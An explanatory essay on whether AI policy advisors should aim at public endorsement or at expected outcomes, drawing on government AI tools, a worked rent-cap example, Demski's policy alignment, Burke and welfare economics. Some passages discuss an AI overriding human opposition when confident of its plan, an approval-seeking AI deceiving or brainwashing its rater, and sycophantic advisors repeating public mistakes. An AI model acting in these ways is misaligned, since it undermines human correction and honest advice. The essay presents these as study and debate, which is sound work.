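# Should AI policy advisors recommend what the public endorses or what is expected to work best?

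## What the two objectives are and how they come apart

An AI policy advisor is an AI system that recommends or ranks public policies for officials or citizens, who make the final decision. Most current advisors run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and can be trained further to answer questions, summarise documents and argue for a course of action. An advisor's developers must decide what counts as a good recommendation. Under the endorsement objective, the advisor aims to recommend the policy that most people approve of, given their present beliefs. Under the outcome objective, it aims to recommend the policy with the best expected results for people, according to its own forecast.

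The two objectives lead to the same advice on many questions, because people often know well enough what is good for them. They lead to different advice when many people are mistaken about how a policy works. Many such cases come from economics, where the intuitive beliefs that people without training hold about markets, prices and trade are called folk economics. For example, a voter looking for a flat may support a limit on rents because they believe it will make flats easier to find. If the limit actually makes them harder to find, an advisor that follows the voter's approval will recommend it and one that follows the voter's interest will recommend against it, though a defender of either can say that it serves the voter.

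### How governments use AI in policy work

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares the reasoning of six models with the official justifications for Romanian bills. It treats commercial language models as a new kind of advisory tool that can analyse legislation and produce strategic recommendations on demand.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving such a tool a formal place. In June 2025, according to the Dubai Media Office, the country's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. In September 2026 the cabinet approved a more specific system, the Cabinet AI Advisor. *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the Dubai Media Office's announcement, describes 32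 specialised AI advisors that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before the cabinet, relate it to national priorities and practice elsewhere, and make recommendations. This is close to an outcome objective, and the description includes no step for finding out what residents approve of.

British tools have so far done narrower work. Consult, which the government built, sorts free-text replies to public consultations into themes. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reported that officials had used it on more than 50,000 responses to the water sector review that informed the decision to abolish the water regulator, Ofwat. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts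 needed 22 hours to check it. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult somewhat because it had two chances to match. But on a standard measure of agreement, Consult also scored higher with each group (0.79 and 0.82) than the groups did with each other (0.74).

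Consult shows officials what respondents want but doesn't recommend a policy. An advisor with an endorsement objective would need that information, although the people who answer a consultation are rarely a fair sample of the public. Another British tool, Parlex, analyses years of debates to indicate how parliament, rather than the public, might react to a new policy, according to the UK government's *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*. PolicyEngine instead estimates a policy's effects. It is an open-source model that simulates tax and benefit changes on survey data about British households, and HM Treasury is exploring wider use of it. It is a conventional simulation, not a chatbot, but an AI policy advisor could use its forecasts.

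ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to write federal regulations. A presenter told staff that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for review in 30 days. One employee understood the presenter to mean that the staff's job would be to proofread.

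### Advising and deciding

In all of these cases a person formally decides, but whether they really do depends on their having the time, knowledge and standing to say no. An official with 20 minutes to check a long draft on pipeline safety may sign a decision that the model has in effect made. The Emirati announcement raises the same doubt, because the cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

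*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) recommends that policymakers keep the ability to do the work without the model, check its output against original sources, and name a specific person who answers for each decision to which the model contributed. These conditions are a workable test of whether a system is truly an advisor. Where officials have lost the ability to check, the choice of objective matters more, because no one can catch a bad recommendation before it becomes policy.

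Advice also has influence when officials do check it. In an article listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao points out that when an agency changes its AI vendor, it may also change what the system detects, downplays or misses. The way a language model is used to read documents matters too. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge ran 63 United Nations documents through four ways of using language models and found no technical criterion for choosing among them. Officials had to choose on other grounds, such as cost, depth and oversight.

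### How developers train models on human ratings

Before a language model is used for policy advice, its training has already favoured answers that people approve of. Fourie and colleagues divide training into three stages: pre-training on a very large body of text, fine-tuning on smaller datasets for particular tasks, and an alignment stage that adjusts the model towards human preferences and safety requirements. In a common version of the alignment stage, the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which scores answers so that the scores predict the choices. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. The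 developer then uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model by reward, to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Raters can read a policy recommendation, but they cannot watch the policy operate for ten years, so their ratings partly reflect what they already believe about it.

### Three quantities for a policy

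Even without AI, governments confuse public approval with results or measure neither. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, gives an example of each from the British Ministry of Justice. In 2014 the ministry relied on a bad forecast of £10.4 billion in economic benefits when it handed low- and medium-risk probation cases to 21 private companies. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. In 2022 the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", saying that soft language had damaged public confidence. This was a guess about approval, since Gilbert, a former Downing Street official, found no polling on whether the public held a view.

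To distinguish the two objectives, consider a proposed policy a for a community of n people. Let gᵢ(a, b) be what person i would gain from a, compared with leaving things as they are, if the world worked as the beliefs b describe. A loss counts as a negative gain. Let bᵢ be person i's current beliefs and f the advisor's forecast. If f covers several possible results, gᵢ(a, f) is the average gain across them, weighted by probability.

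Endorsement is the share of people who expect to gain from a under their own beliefs:

E(a) = (number of people i with gᵢ(a, bᵢ) > 0) / n

Expected outcome is the weighted sum of everyone's gains under the advisor's forecast, where wᵢ is the weight on person i:

W(a) = w₁g₁(a, f) + w₂g₂(a, f) + … + wₙgₙ(a, f)

Informed endorsement is the share of people who expect to gain once they hold the forecast's beliefs:

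I(a) = (number of people i with gᵢ(a, f) > 0) / n

E and I differ only in the beliefs they use. I and W use the same beliefs but combine people's outcomes differently. I counts supporters, so a person who gains $10 counts as much as one who gains $10,000, while W adds up the amounts. An advisor that maximises E can therefore disagree with one that maximises W because some people's beliefs are wrong, because the two objectives combine outcomes differently, or both.

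The definitions simplify by treating approval as based on personal gain, whereas people also support policies because they think them fair or because others need them. The weights in W are a value judgement and can't be derived from a forecast. Equal weights treat a dollar as worth the same to everyone, and a government that cares more about the poor would give them more weight. Informed endorsement also depends on the forecast being right. If f is wrong, I(a) is only the support that a would have if everyone shared the advisor's mistake.

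### An invented example: a rent cap

Suppose a town of 1,000 households is considering a cap on rents. The numbers are invented and are not evidence of what real rent controls have done. In the town, 550 households already rent, 250 are looking for a home to rent, and 200 own property that they let. The public believes the cap will simply move money from owners to everyone who rents or wants to.

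The advisor's forecast includes the equilibrium effect, which the public leaves out. This is the part of a policy's result that comes from people changing their behaviour in response to it. Some owners sell their flats or stop letting them, so people looking for a home search for longer and pay more for the flats that remain. Other owners spend less on repairs, which offsets part of what sitting tenants save.

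| | Households | Yearly gain each, as the public believes | Yearly gain each, under the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting tenants | 550 | +$1,200 | +$700 |
| Home-seekers | 250 | +$1,200 | −$2,000 |
| Owners | 200 | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | +$560,000 | −$515,000 |
| Share expecting to gain | | 80% | 55% |

Endorsement is 80%, since tenants and home-seekers both expect to gain. On the public's beliefs, these 800 households gain $960,000 a year between them and the owners lose $400,000, for a net gain of $560,000. Under the forecast, with equal weights, the tenants gain $385,000 a year, the home-seekers lose $500,000 and the owners lose $400,000, for a net loss of $515,000. An advisor with the endorsement objective therefore recommends the cap, and one with the outcome objective recommends against it.

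The total is still negative, at −$115,000, if the advisor leaves out the owners, as a supporter of the cap might suggest on the grounds that they can afford the loss. This is because the home-seekers lose more than the tenants gain. With the owners left out, the cap comes out ahead only if the advisor counts a tenant's dollar as worth at least 1.3 times a home-seeker's. If owners and home-seekers count equally, a tenant's dollar has to be worth at least about 2.3 times theirs. Someone might defend such weights, perhaps because losing a home is worse than failing to find one, but they would have to do so with an argument about values.

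Now suppose that everyone learns the forecast and believes it. The 250 home-seekers, who supported the cap because of a false belief, change sides, and support falls from 80% to 55%. The sitting tenants were also mistaken, but only about the size of their gain. They would still gain $700 a year, so they still support the cap. Their interests conflict with those of the other 450 households, and more information wouldn't change that. A fully informed majority still wants a cap that the forecast shows to be a net loss, so information alone need not make the two objectives agree.

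Whether it does depends on who lives in the town. With 490 sitting tenants and 310 home-seekers, the same correction would cut support from 80% to 49%, and the informed majority would agree with the forecast. A false belief doesn't always make the objectives conflict. If the cap saved each sitting tenant $2,000, the original town would gain $200,000 overall, and the cap would be the better choice under both objectives even though every home-seeker was wrong about it.

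The conflict between the two objectives also depends on which policies are considered. Suppose the town could leave rents alone and pay each sitting tenant $800 a year, raising the $440,000 from the other 450 households at about $978 each. Leaving aside the cost of collecting the money, the town as a whole would neither gain nor lose. Under the forecast, every household does better with this payment than with the cap, because tenants get $800 instead of $700 and everyone else loses $978 instead of $2,000. Under their present beliefs, though, tenants and home-seekers expect more from the cap, so 80% of the town would choose it over the payment. If everyone believed the forecast, the whole town would prefer the payment. An advisor that scored only the proposed cap would miss this, but it might avoid part of the conflict by searching for other policies.

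All of these comparisons assume that the forecast is correct. Deciding how likely it must be to be correct before an advisor should act on it requires a separate calculation.

### Three views of what an advisor should do

One view is that an AI policy advisor should recommend what the public endorses, because the public has the right to decide and forecasts of a policy's effects may be wrong. Another is that it should recommend what is expected to work best, because people support policies mainly for what they expect them to achieve. A third is that it should inform people before asking them, so that its recommendation rests on their own judgement and on sound beliefs.

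Actual proposals tend to mix the two objectives. RAND, an American research organisation, tried a procedure in which a language model drafts policy provisions, virtual stakeholders evaluate them, and the model keeps the changes that better satisfy the stated requirements. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) reports that a strategy against violent crime written this way was more detailed and closer to the evidence than one written from a single request, though suited only to starting a discussion among people. The procedure uses simulated approval to improve the content, so the simulated stakeholders' mistaken beliefs carry over into the draft.

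Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, start closer to endorsement. They propose that the US government test models on hypothetical cases, put the same cases to a representative panel of the public, and give preference in procurement to the models whose conclusions and reasoning are closest to the panel's. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is that the score rewards similarity rather than quality, so a model can score higher by repeating the public's mistakes. They call this danger "policy-analysis sycophancy", after language models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate.

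Frazier and Reddie's remedy for technical subjects is to have a committee assemble the facts and competing arguments, which a randomly chosen panel of lay people studies before judging. In the notation above, this replaces E with something close to I, and the forecast f with the committee's record. They concede that in the most specialised fields the panel will follow whichever expert framing persuades it most, so the score measures agreement with the committee as much as with the public.

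## The case for recommending what the public endorses

Long before AI, political theorists debated whether representatives should be delegates, who vote as their constituents wish, or trustees, who vote by their own judgement of their constituents' interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Edmund Burke defended trustees by arguing that a man elected by Bristol becomes a member of Parliament, not of Bristol, and owes his service to the whole nation. James Madison, whom the entry places on the delegates' side, warned that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm."

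An AI policy advisor with the endorsement objective is a kind of delegate, and the case for it is based on Madison's warning. A trustee's recommendations are only as good as its judgement, and people who know too little to judge a policy may also know too little to tell whether a trustee is wise or merely confident. There is also a moral objection to overriding people for their own good, but the arguments below don't depend on it.

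Some evidence suggests that an AI trustee's votes partly reflect the model's own opinions. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four language models, now several generations old, vote on behalf of 100 fictional Americans. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be in the short and long term if the proposal passed or failed, then voted for the outcome with the higher weighted total. On contested proposals, such as raising immigration or the minimum wage, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved closer to the model's default answer, the one it gave when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Across the models, it rose from 19% to 62% for Republican voters and fell from 92% to 86%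 for Democratic voters.

The same trustees, except for one small model, also moved towards the experts on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. But the models' default answers matched the expert consensus on every one of those questions, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees were following the evidence or just their defaults. A language model invented the voters, so no one could ask them whether a trustee had served them well.

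### Human beliefs or the AI's beliefs

*Policy Alignment* (Demski, 2018) makes a more general argument. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "policy" in the technical sense of an agent's rule for choosing its actions, but the argument applies to public policy too. Demski argues that an AI that has learned exactly what a person values should do what the person would want it to do, which depends on the person's beliefs as well as their values. The alternative, which seems obvious, is for the AI to pursue those values using the best information it has.

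Let s stand for a way the world might turn out, and U(s) for how good the person finds it. Let a stand for the proposition that the AI takes a certain action after seeing certain evidence. The usual approach, value learning, picks the action that maximises

Σₛ P_AI(s | a) · U(s)

where P_AI(s | a) is the probability that the AI gives to s if a is true. Policy alignment picks the action that maximises

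Σₛ P_H(s | a) · U(s)

where P_H is the human's probability. The values are the same in both formulas and only the beliefs differ. For one of the home-seekers in the invented town with the rent cap, value learning scores the cap at −$2,000 a year. Policy alignment scores it at +$1,200, provided that the home-seeker gives the advisor's forecast no weight.

### Why behaviour doesn't separate beliefs from values

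Value learning requires the AI to keep a person's values and discard their beliefs, but it may not be able to tell them apart. A resident might vote against a $10 levy that would prevent a flood. They might put the chance of a flood at 1% and count it as a $500 loss, or put the chance at 10% and count it as a $50 loss. Either way the levy is worth only $5 to them, so the AI can't tell from the vote which explanation is right.

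Now suppose the advisor knows that the true chance is 10%. If the resident would lose $500, the levy is worth $50, and an advisor with the outcome objective should recommend it. If the resident would lose only $50, that advisor should recommend against the levy. The vote is the same in both cases, so the advisor has to guess how much the resident would lose, and if it guesses wrong, it will "correct" a value as if it were a mistake. An advisor with the endorsement objective needs only the vote, so it doesn't have to guess.

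In this example a few more questions would settle the matter. But a mathematical result goes further. Demski calls it Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. *Probability is real and value is complex*, another of Demski's posts, explains it with geometry. Each event E has a probability P(E) and a value V(E), and their product is Q(E) = P(E) × V(E). The event is represented by an arrow that runs P(E) to the right and Q(E) upwards. The slope of the arrow, Q/P, is the event's value, so a steeper arrow means a better event. If two events can't both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows.

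If all the arrows turn by the same angle, every probability and value changes, but the arrows still add up in the same way. As long as none turns past the vertical, the steepest arrow is still the steepest. The new numbers therefore describe a person with different beliefs and values who ranks everything in the same order.

The post's example is a traveller at a fork in the road. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The traveller thinks the two worlds are equally likely and has no idea yet which path they will take. Turning the arrows by 30 degrees and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% gives the following.

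| Event | Probability | Value | Probability after rotation | Value after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path (city) | 25% | +1.00 | 10.6% | +3.73 |
| Left World, right path (bandits) | 25% | −1.00 | 39.4% | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path (swamp) | 25% | −0.50 | 32.2% | +0.06 |
| Right World, right path (village) | 25% | +0.50 | 17.8% | +1.51 |
| Going left | 50% | +0.25 | 42.8% | +0.97 |
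| Going right | 50% | −0.25 | 57.2% | +0.29 |

Both travellers go left and rank the four destinations in the same order, with the city first and the bandits last. But the rotated traveller has the odd belief that going left makes it 75% likely that they are in Right World, and has odd values that exactly offset that belief.

How much this matters for policy advice depends on what the advisor can observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, in Jeffrey's theory the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory yields a single set, but it makes stronger assumptions, including that people have preferences over artificial gambles, some of which make no sense. The philosopher James Joyce suggests adding conditions on people's beliefs. A pollster can simply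 ask people what they think a rent cap will do. The argument is therefore strongest against an advisor that infers what people value from their votes or ratings alone, and weaker against one that also asks about their beliefs.

### When there is no time to settle a disagreement

Demski's main example is an AI whose prior, the beliefs it started from, differs greatly from that of the humans it serves. Given all the evidence so far, the AI thinks a certain plan will very probably have many good consequences, and the humans think it will very probably have many bad ones. The AI has to decide before anyone can test the hypotheses on which they differ. A value-learning AI carries out the plan because, by its own beliefs, the plan serves human values. A policy-aligned AI doesn't, because the humans wouldn't want it to.

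Demski thinks the policy-aligned AI does the right thing. The humans can't distinguish an AI that understands more than they do from one that is overconfident, and they would reasonably want to stop either. The example also bears on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A value learner that is sure of its plan can treat human opposition as a mistake. A policy-aligned AI can be just as sure of its plan and still give way, if it thinks people would want it to. Demski admits that it might instead conclude that people don't want it to give way.

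Demski questions how the AI and the humans could come to disagree so badly with no time left, since people want a say in big decisions about their future and an AI that had really learned their values should have set up safeguards earlier. An advisor on housing or tax is also rarely in such a hurry, and it doesn't carry out its own plans. But extra time doesn't always resolve a disagreement about policy. The council may debate a rent law for months, and the advisor and the public may still disagree just as much when it votes, because only the law's results would settle the matter.

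### The lottery ticket

One objection is that human beliefs are often wrong, and an AI that has to rely on them can't make full use of what it knows. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with the post on these grounds. *Alignment Newsletter #13* (Shah, 2018) compares the post's position to arguing that an AI should imitate people instead of working out what they want, though Shah called this comparison a strawman. In the comments on *Policy Alignment*, Shah argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery number should buy the ticket, even if a person who is unaware that it knows the number would prefer that it didn't. Explaining first would be better, but the example assumes the AI can't, perhaps because the number came from a very complex simulation.

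In Demski's reply, whether a policy-aligned AI buys the lottery ticket depends on whether the person thinks the AI is well calibrated, meaning that the things it calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Someone who thinks the AI is badly calibrated about lottery tickets has no reason to want it to buy one. Someone who thinks it is well calibrated will like the general rule "when the AI is confident of a number, it buys the ticket", even without knowing the winning number, because they think an AI that is confident of a number is probably right. A policy-aligned AI will therefore buy the ticket. This is why the formula above evaluates an action together with the evidence that prompts it.

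More generally, if people trust some algorithm's beliefs more than their own, an AI can use those beliefs and still be doing what people want. Philosophers have a similar idea. *Deference done better*, by Kevin Dorst and colleagues, defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with that person's opinions instead of your own. *Local Trust*, an online essay, gives the example of a bet on whether it will rain, where you must choose whether to let Alice decide for you before you learn how likely she thinks rain is. You think she is a little overconfident when she is 75% confident, so hearing that she was would make you only 70% confident, but you are still better off letting her decide.

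So people can endorse an advisor without endorsing each of its recommendations. Suppose 80% of the invented town wants the rent cap, but 70% told the council beforehand that it should follow an advisor that has forecast rents accurately in other towns. If the advisor then recommends against the cap, it has done what the town asked, yet it fails under the endorsement objective as usually stated, which considers only approval of the policy. Defenders of that objective have good reason to widen it to include approval of the advisor, because the advisor could then use what it knows.

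Demski concedes that the wider version has a weakness, because people may be wrong about which algorithms to trust. This is easy to miss in the lottery example, where a mistake loses only the price of a ticket. If a ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million, buying is worthwhile as long as the AI has more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of being right. When a wrong recommendation would harm a town as much as a right one would help it, the chance has to be above 50%, and residents need a record of past forecasts to judge whether it is. They may also trust the advisor to forecast rents but not to decide how to weigh a tenant's dollar against a home-seeker's.

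Shah wasn't fully persuaded, objecting that if the AI explains its plan and people come to approve of it, they have changed their minds, and an AI that aims at approval has a reason to change them by whatever means work. Demski agreed that an AI with perfectly true beliefs and perfectly known values would be good enough, even if it couldn't justify itself to anyone, but doubted that anyone could build one. Their remaining disagreement was largely about what to do with an AI that might be wrong. One commenter proposed a compromise in which the AI acts on its own beliefs but asks whenever its choice differs too much from what people would approve.

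### Approval before or after the fact

An AI safety proposal from the 2010s partly answers the worry about manipulation. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, suggested building "approval-directed agents", which choose each action by estimating how highly a human overseer would rate it on reflection. Steven Byrnes revisited the idea in 2026 in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. An AI that tries to get a high rating later can do so by deceiving or brainwashing the person who gives it. If the AI instead judges each plan by what the person as they are now would think of it, a plan to brainwash them gets a low rating and the AI drops it.

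An advisor could apply the same test by estimating what residents today would think of its whole plan, including any advertising campaign used to promote it. A campaign full of false claims would then count against the plan, whereas it may raise the advisor's score if a ministry judges the advisor by next year's polls.

Byrnes describes two problems and has no solution to either. First, people can't rate the millions of plans that an AI considers, so the AI needs a learned imitation of those people, which may differ from the real ones. Second, the imitation knows only what the people know, but an AI might, in Byrnes's example, invent nanotechnology with ideas its overseer has never heard of. An advisor faces a milder version of the second problem when a town has never thought about how landlords respond to a rent cap, unless the town has chosen to defer to the advisor on that question.

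### Scoring models against a panel of citizens

Governments that want to apply the endorsement objective also have to find out what the public thinks. Frazier and Reddie, who propose matching government AI to a representative panel, call the quality they want to measure "public reasoning fidelity". They cite *Washington Post* tests in which only two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, gave politically neutral answers to policy questions most of the time. An agency's choice of model therefore also determines the political leanings of the advice it gets, usually without the agency knowing what they are.

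Under the proposal, Congress would create a commission with a separate committee for each area of government, such as policing or the courts. Each committee writes hypothetical cases and keeps them sealed until the test, so that AI companies can't train their models on them. It then gives the panel and the models the same factual record and competing arguments. A model that reaches the panel's conclusion for reasons the panel rejects scores lower than one that matches the panel's reasons too.

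A lottery picks the panel's members, which protects the panel from political capture. The commission is more exposed, so Frazier and Reddie propose staggered six-year terms and a rule that no party may hold more than a bare majority of seats.

The risk that the score rewards the public's mistakes could grow as the score is used. Frazier and Reddie expect companies to train their models to score well once contracts depend on it, and perhaps to neglect methods that would make models reason better than the public does. As a remedy, they propose an informed panel modelled on citizens' assemblies in British Columbia and Ireland, which is a large concession to the view that people should be informed before they are asked for their opinions.

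On abortion, guns or immigration, the public is split into at least two groups, and almost no one holds the average of their views. On these issues, Frazier and Reddie would stop scoring models against the middle and test whether they can present each side fairly. They would also match the panel to the people a system affects. For a model used in immigration cases, that means the communities that appear before immigration courts, who may see these cases very differently from the electorate as a whole.

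The proposal is stronger as a form of disclosure. Frazier and Reddie don't want the panel to make policy. An official who sees that a model departs from the public's reasoning could still decide that the law or the technical facts justify it, but might have to defend the departure. Similarly, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin recommended judging human representatives by the reasons they give when they go against their constituents' preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

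### Agents that speak for people

A panel can hear only a few people on a few questions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, tested a way to involve more people. An AI agent interviews a person, then argues for their views in a discussion with other agents.

Their main experiment had 746 American participants, recruited to match the population in age, gender, race and political affiliation. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic in AI safety. For privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each participant went through three processes in random order:

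- **Direct discussion:** the participant debated the budget with four AI agents that played other people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

In all three processes, an AI "policy writer" drafted the result. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches a longer questionnaire given after each process; on the 10-point ratings, the agents closed only about half the gap. They closed 82% of the gap on procedural fairness, and the remaining difference from direct discussion was not statistically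 significant.

The study is good evidence that people accept a process more readily when an agent argues on their behalf. It provides little evidence about whether the budgets were any good, because the researchers didn't try to measure that. The participants also didn't debate other humans, and when the researchers asked whether they would prefer that to having an agent, they split evenly.

The study also shows that endorsement can be unstable. Participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after their agent had spoken for them. An advisor that recommends what people endorse would have to choose between their opinions before and after deliberation. Approval can also come too easily. In an earlier trial with simulated people, agents drafted written rules for governing swarms of AI agents, and all 1,000 deliberations ended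 at the first opportunity because everyone already agreed. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because setting a budget requires trade-offs.

Finally, some people's agents had more influence than others'. In 5,947 simulated debates, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later in the round. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than the rest, and those on Mistral Large had less. One human participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled", and 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system to gain undue influence. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same limited number of turns and letting it choose when to use them, but they haven't yet tested whether this makes the outcome fairer.

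## The case for recommending what is expected to work best

Burke defended the trustee in November 1774, just after Bristol elected him to Parliament. A colleague had told the voters that his will ought to give way to theirs. In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke replied that this would be right if government were a matter of will, but he thought it was a matter of "reason and judgment". A member who gives up his judgement for his voters' opinion therefore "betrays, instead of serving" them, he argued.

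Burke said that voters' wishes should carry great weight with a member of Parliament, who should always put their interests before his own. But he objected to binding instructions, partly because voters who issue them decide before the debate has happened, perhaps 300 miles from the people who hear the arguments. An opinion poll on a rent cap has the same defect if it records what people think before they have seen the evidence.

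Voters could punish Burke for his independence, and they did. According to an editor's introduction to his speech, Burke went against Bristol's wishes on issues such as Irish trade, withdrew from the 1780 election there because he couldn't win, and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. An AI policy advisor never faces an election, but it also has less power than Burke did because it only advises.

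### Wanting a policy for its results

Most supporters of a rent cap want it as a way to pay less rent or find a flat. If they are wrong about its effects, an advisor that recommends the cap doesn't help them get what they wanted from it. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold because the patient asked for them makes the same mistake.

This argument doesn't cover policies that people support or oppose on principle. Someone who opposes the death penalty because they think the state has no right to kill isn't predicting its effect on crime, so better data on crime gives an advisor no reason to overrule them.

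The argument therefore depends on a distinction between tastes and beliefs, which Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, illustrate with two trades. Alice gives Bob her banana for his apple because she prefers apples and he prefers bananas. Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two in three, and Bill thinks it is one in three. Both trades have the same mathematical form, and everyone expects to gain. They differ because Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, while a preference for apples can't be wrong. The paper quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who observed that it makes sense to ask an expert about probabilities but not about what one's tastes should be. On this view, an advisor should let people set the aims and use the best available beliefs about how to achieve them.

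### The Pareto principle and the duel

Welfare economics, the study of how to judge whether one state of society is better than another, has a formal version of this argument. It concerns the Pareto principle, under which society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. An advisor with the endorsement objective could hardly have stronger support for a policy than unanimous approval, so if unanimous approval can fail to justify a policy, majority approval can too.

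The principle works well when people agree on the probabilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered people who all face the same known risks and choose by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values they place on the possible outcomes. He showed that if society chooses in the same way and follows their preferences whenever they all agree, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

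The trouble starts when beliefs differ. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel that one of them will not survive. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. If a gentleman thinks his chance of winning is p, the duel is worth this much to him:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

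This is positive only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each gentleman is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, the duel is worth +0.1 to each of them, so both prefer to fight, and under the Pareto principle society should also prefer that they fight.

The gentlemen's estimates of their own chances of winning add up to at least 170%, but the actual chances have to add up to 100%. The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5, so their combined payoff is −4 whoever wins. If they shared any single belief about their chances, at least one of them would therefore back down. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society can't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, but not that society should forbid it.

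The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin named this problem spurious unanimity, meaning agreement on a choice that rests on conflicting beliefs, at least one of which must be wrong. In a political example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds majority rule because each camp believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. The problem can arise even among people who consider the same range of beliefs plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example with two politicians.

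### A weaker condition and what it implies

Economists have known since 1979 that the full Pareto principle, which requires society to respect every unanimous preference, causes problems when people's beliefs differ. A society that follows the principle and has consistent beliefs and values of its own must take its beliefs or its values from a single person. Under a stricter form of the principle, no such society is possible. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends this kind of result to societies with more flexible preferences.

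Gilboa and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the principle only to what they call lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. Their restricted Pareto condition is that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. A prize that depends on a fair coin is a lottery in this sense, and the duel isn't. They prove that the condition holds exactly when society's probabilities P₀ and utilities U₀ combine those of the n individuals in this way:

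P₀ = a₁P₁ + a₂P₂ + … + aₙPₙ, where the a's add up to 1

U₀ = b₁U₁ + b₂U₂ + … + bₙUₙ

Some of the weights could be negative, but further conditions rule this out and make society's belief a true weighted average. With equal weights, society gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning. At those odds, the duel is worth −2 to each of them, so society prefers to call it off even though both want to fight.

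An AI advisor could ask people separately what they believe and what they value, average each, and recommend the policy that scores best by those averages, even if everyone preferred another. This requires the advisor to distinguish people's beliefs from their values, which Demski argues it can't do from behaviour alone.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) makes a more general argument that doesn't need a theorem. Anyone who ranks policies on behalf of society needs reasons for the ranking. People's preference for a policy isn't a reason by itself, since they may have overlooked its consequences. So whoever ranks the policies has to look at why people prefer them, and if people agree on a policy for conflicting reasons, their agreement counts neither for nor against it.

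In Mongin's example, an international organisation could pay for a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a richer, fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country wants the traditional way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep it and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group is mistaken about what it will do. Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't base its case for funding the bridge on their agreement.

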